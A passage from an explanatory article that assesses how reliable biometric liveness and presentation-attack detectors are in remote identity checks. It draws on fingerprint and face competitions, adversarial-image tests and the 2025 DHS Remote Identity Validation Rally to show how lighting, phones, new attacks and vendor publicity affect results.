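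*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* also shows how much this can matter. The researchers, most of them at a US testing laboratory, photographed the faces of 634 paid volunteers with three phone models and ran nine commercial detectors on the images. The vendors had set their detectors to aim for a BPCER of 1%. The researchers counted how many stayed below 3% on all three phones:

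| Condition | Detectors below 3% on every phone |
|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 |
| Office-level lighting, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 |

One detector rejected no genuine faces in office lighting but 66% of those captured on an iPhone in low light. Another also rejected none in office lighting but 21% of those the app captured on a Samsung phone. Both detectors would have been among the best if judged only by the staff-guided office photographs. The study measured only false rejections, so it doesn't show whether attacks also succeed more often in poor light.

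An unfamiliar phone can have a similar effect. In the fingerprint competition, Dermalog's program for photographed fingers correctly classified at least 95% of the images from two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, but it rejected 93% of the genuine fingers photographed with a Huawei. According to Orrù and colleagues, the company had trained it on images from some of the phones in the test, but none from the Huawei.

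A detector can be too slow to use. Some entries in the 2025 identity-card competition took one or two minutes per image. At one minute each, 10,000 applications would take a single machine almost seven days. Orrù and colleagues included speed in the score for one of their challenges. The three programs for ordinary scanners took between 27 and 560 milliseconds per image.

### New and injected attacks

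A fixed test set contains only attacks that its organisers knew about. Orrù and colleagues included ScreenSpoof, a method published in 2022 in which the attacker makes a fake finger from a photograph of a mark left on a phone screen. JIIOV Technology's entry accepted about 7% of conventional fakes, which are made from moulds with the finger owner's cooperation, but 46% of the ScreenSpoof fakes on one scanner and 49% on the other. Its BPCER stayed below 2% throughout, so a bank that monitored only complaints from genuine users would have missed the problem.

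Injected images need a separate test. A detector may recognise a photograph of a screen by its moiré pattern, but a digital image fed straight into the software has no such pattern. Some competitions include digital attacks, which made up 40 of the 54 attack types in the face challenge by Ma and colleagues. But these attacks test only whether the detector recognises a fake image, not whether the app detects that the camera has been bypassed. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, covers injection attacks. SecurityBrief's *iProov tech earns top rating for injection attack defence* (2026) describes a laboratory test against it, in which iProov's face product met the "High" level. A buyer should ask for such a result as well as any competition place.

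### Attackers who adapt

A competition runs each detector once, on attacks that nobody designed to beat that particular detector. Real attackers can try again. If a detector accepts 5% of attacks and every attempt is independent, an attacker has a better-than-even chance of success within 14 attempts. One who learns from each rejection will probably need fewer. A bank can reduce this risk by limiting attempts per person and device, but competition scores don't reflect such limits.

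Orrù and colleagues tested one part of this problem in the fingerprint competition's adversarial challenge. They assumed an attacker who doesn't know how the detectors work inside, so they trained a substitute detector on older fingerprint images. They made small changes to images of fake fingers so that the substitute would accept them, then ran the three entries on the changed images. They altered the digital images rather than making new physical fakes, so a real attacker would also have to get past the scanner.

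The table combines their results for six fake-finger materials, with 2,954 images in total. It leaves out a seventh, whose published figures are all the same before and after the change, possibly because the organisers scored the same images twice.

| Entry | Fakes accepted before | Fakes accepted after | Images not processed before | Images not processed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIIOV | 25.9% | 40.6% | 0% | 0% |
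| UNIFESP | 16.6% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Dermalog | 17.8% | below 0.1% | 10.2% | 57.3% |

The attack worked only against JIIOV's detector, and only on four of the six materials. On one of those, the share of fakes the detector accepted rose from 31% to 78%. The changes made the detector from UNIFESP, a university team, better at recognising the fakes. Dermalog's program failed to process more than half of the changed images, which protects a service only if it rejects images the program can't process.

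UNIFESP's result is weak evidence of robustness. The detector's design probably differed too much from the substitute's for the changes to work on it, and an attacker with a more similar substitute might do better. Orrù and colleagues call their attacks "relatively naive" and expect stronger ones to do more damage. The challenge also gave attackers no feedback, so it did not test an attacker who adjusts each attempt to the detector's last output. UNIFESP's entry would also have been unusable, because when the team combined it with fingerprint matching in another challenge, the system rejected 99.7% of genuine users.

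### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ran a broader test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, with the Transportation Security Administration and NIST. It was held at the Maryland Test Facility, a biometrics testing laboratory, and had separate tracks for matching selfies to identity documents, checking the documents and detecting face attacks. The results for attack detectors came out in 2026.

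The attack-detection track included 12 passive and six active systems. A passive system judges an image or video without asking the user to do anything, and the organisers ran these systems on samples they had already collected. An active system asks for a movement or other response, so real users went through the whole capture process. The organisers set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for APCER, BPCER and time, and also for user satisfaction with the active systems.

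Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems met the APCER threshold, although eight met the BPCER threshold. Three of the six active systems met the APCER threshold or goal. Only one passive and one active system met every threshold. The last column below applies the error rates to the bank with 100 attackers among 10,000 applicants.

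| System | Type | BPCER | APCER | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | below 0.5% | 1.7% | at least 66% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 17% |
| Identy.io | Active | 6% | 0% | 14% |

Identy.io stopped every attack but did not meet the 5% BPCER threshold. Paravision's system took 2.3 seconds and Idemia's took 23, but only Idemia's time includes the user's actions.

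The document track had worse results. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of the seven systems met the target for accepting few forgeries, and a different one met the target for rejecting few genuine documents. No system met both targets, though a bank would need one that did.

For active systems, the rally shows how long people take, whether they are satisfied and whether the capture process works for them, which stored images can't show. Paravision writes that the department found higher error rates among older users for some active systems. Paravision entered a passive system and benefits from repeating this, but a buyer with many older customers should check the department's findings.

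The rally has some of the same gaps as a competition. The laboratory chose the attacks, and a test of presentation attacks doesn't cover injection attacks. The document track used cards from Maryland and California, so a bank in Chile can learn very little from its results. For passive systems, the test was much closer to an ordinary competition than to a trial of the whole product.

The organisers also published the results without company names. This encourages cautious companies to enter, but it lets them decide whether to identify themselves after seeing how they did. The company whose active system had the worst result in every category has little reason to do so. Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track* names Aware, Identy.io, Paravision and Idemia among the companies that identified themselves.

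The companies also choose which facts to mention. Incode announced that it had the second-lowest APCER among the passive systems and had met the thresholds for BPCER and run time. Since only Paravision met the APCER threshold, Incode must have missed it. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) refers to "all 18 vendors", but 18 is the number of systems. Incode entered both groups, so there were at most 17 vendors.

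### Why competitions are still worth running

Without competitions, buyers would mostly have to compare figures that vendors measured on their own fakes. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022) notes that a competition gives developers free third-party testing. Clarkson University and the University of Cagliari, which organise the series, have never competed in it because of a conflict of interest. Competitions can also test many more systems than a laboratory can with volunteers. The rally included 18 face attack detectors and seven document systems, while the 2026 identity-card competition evaluated more than 100 models.

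A poor result is often more informative than a good one. A detector that misses ordinary fakes on stored images is unlikely to do better against people who study its weaknesses. After ruling out technical errors, such as a reversed score scale, a buyer can use competition results to drop weak candidates before paying for a trial. Competitions also reveal specific faults that developers can fix, such as the failures on ScreenSpoof fakes and the Huawei phone. The data can remain useful afterwards. For example, the University of Notre Dame (2025) licenses a dataset from the second task of LivDet-Iris 2025 to researchers.

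A trial with the buyer's own customers measures false rejections well, because clerks can check the rejected applicants and find the genuine ones. But it can't replace a test with known attacks. If an attack succeeds in the trial, the buyer records a new customer and may not discover the fraud for months, if ever. To estimate how many attacks get through, someone has to present known fakes and count how many the detector accepts.
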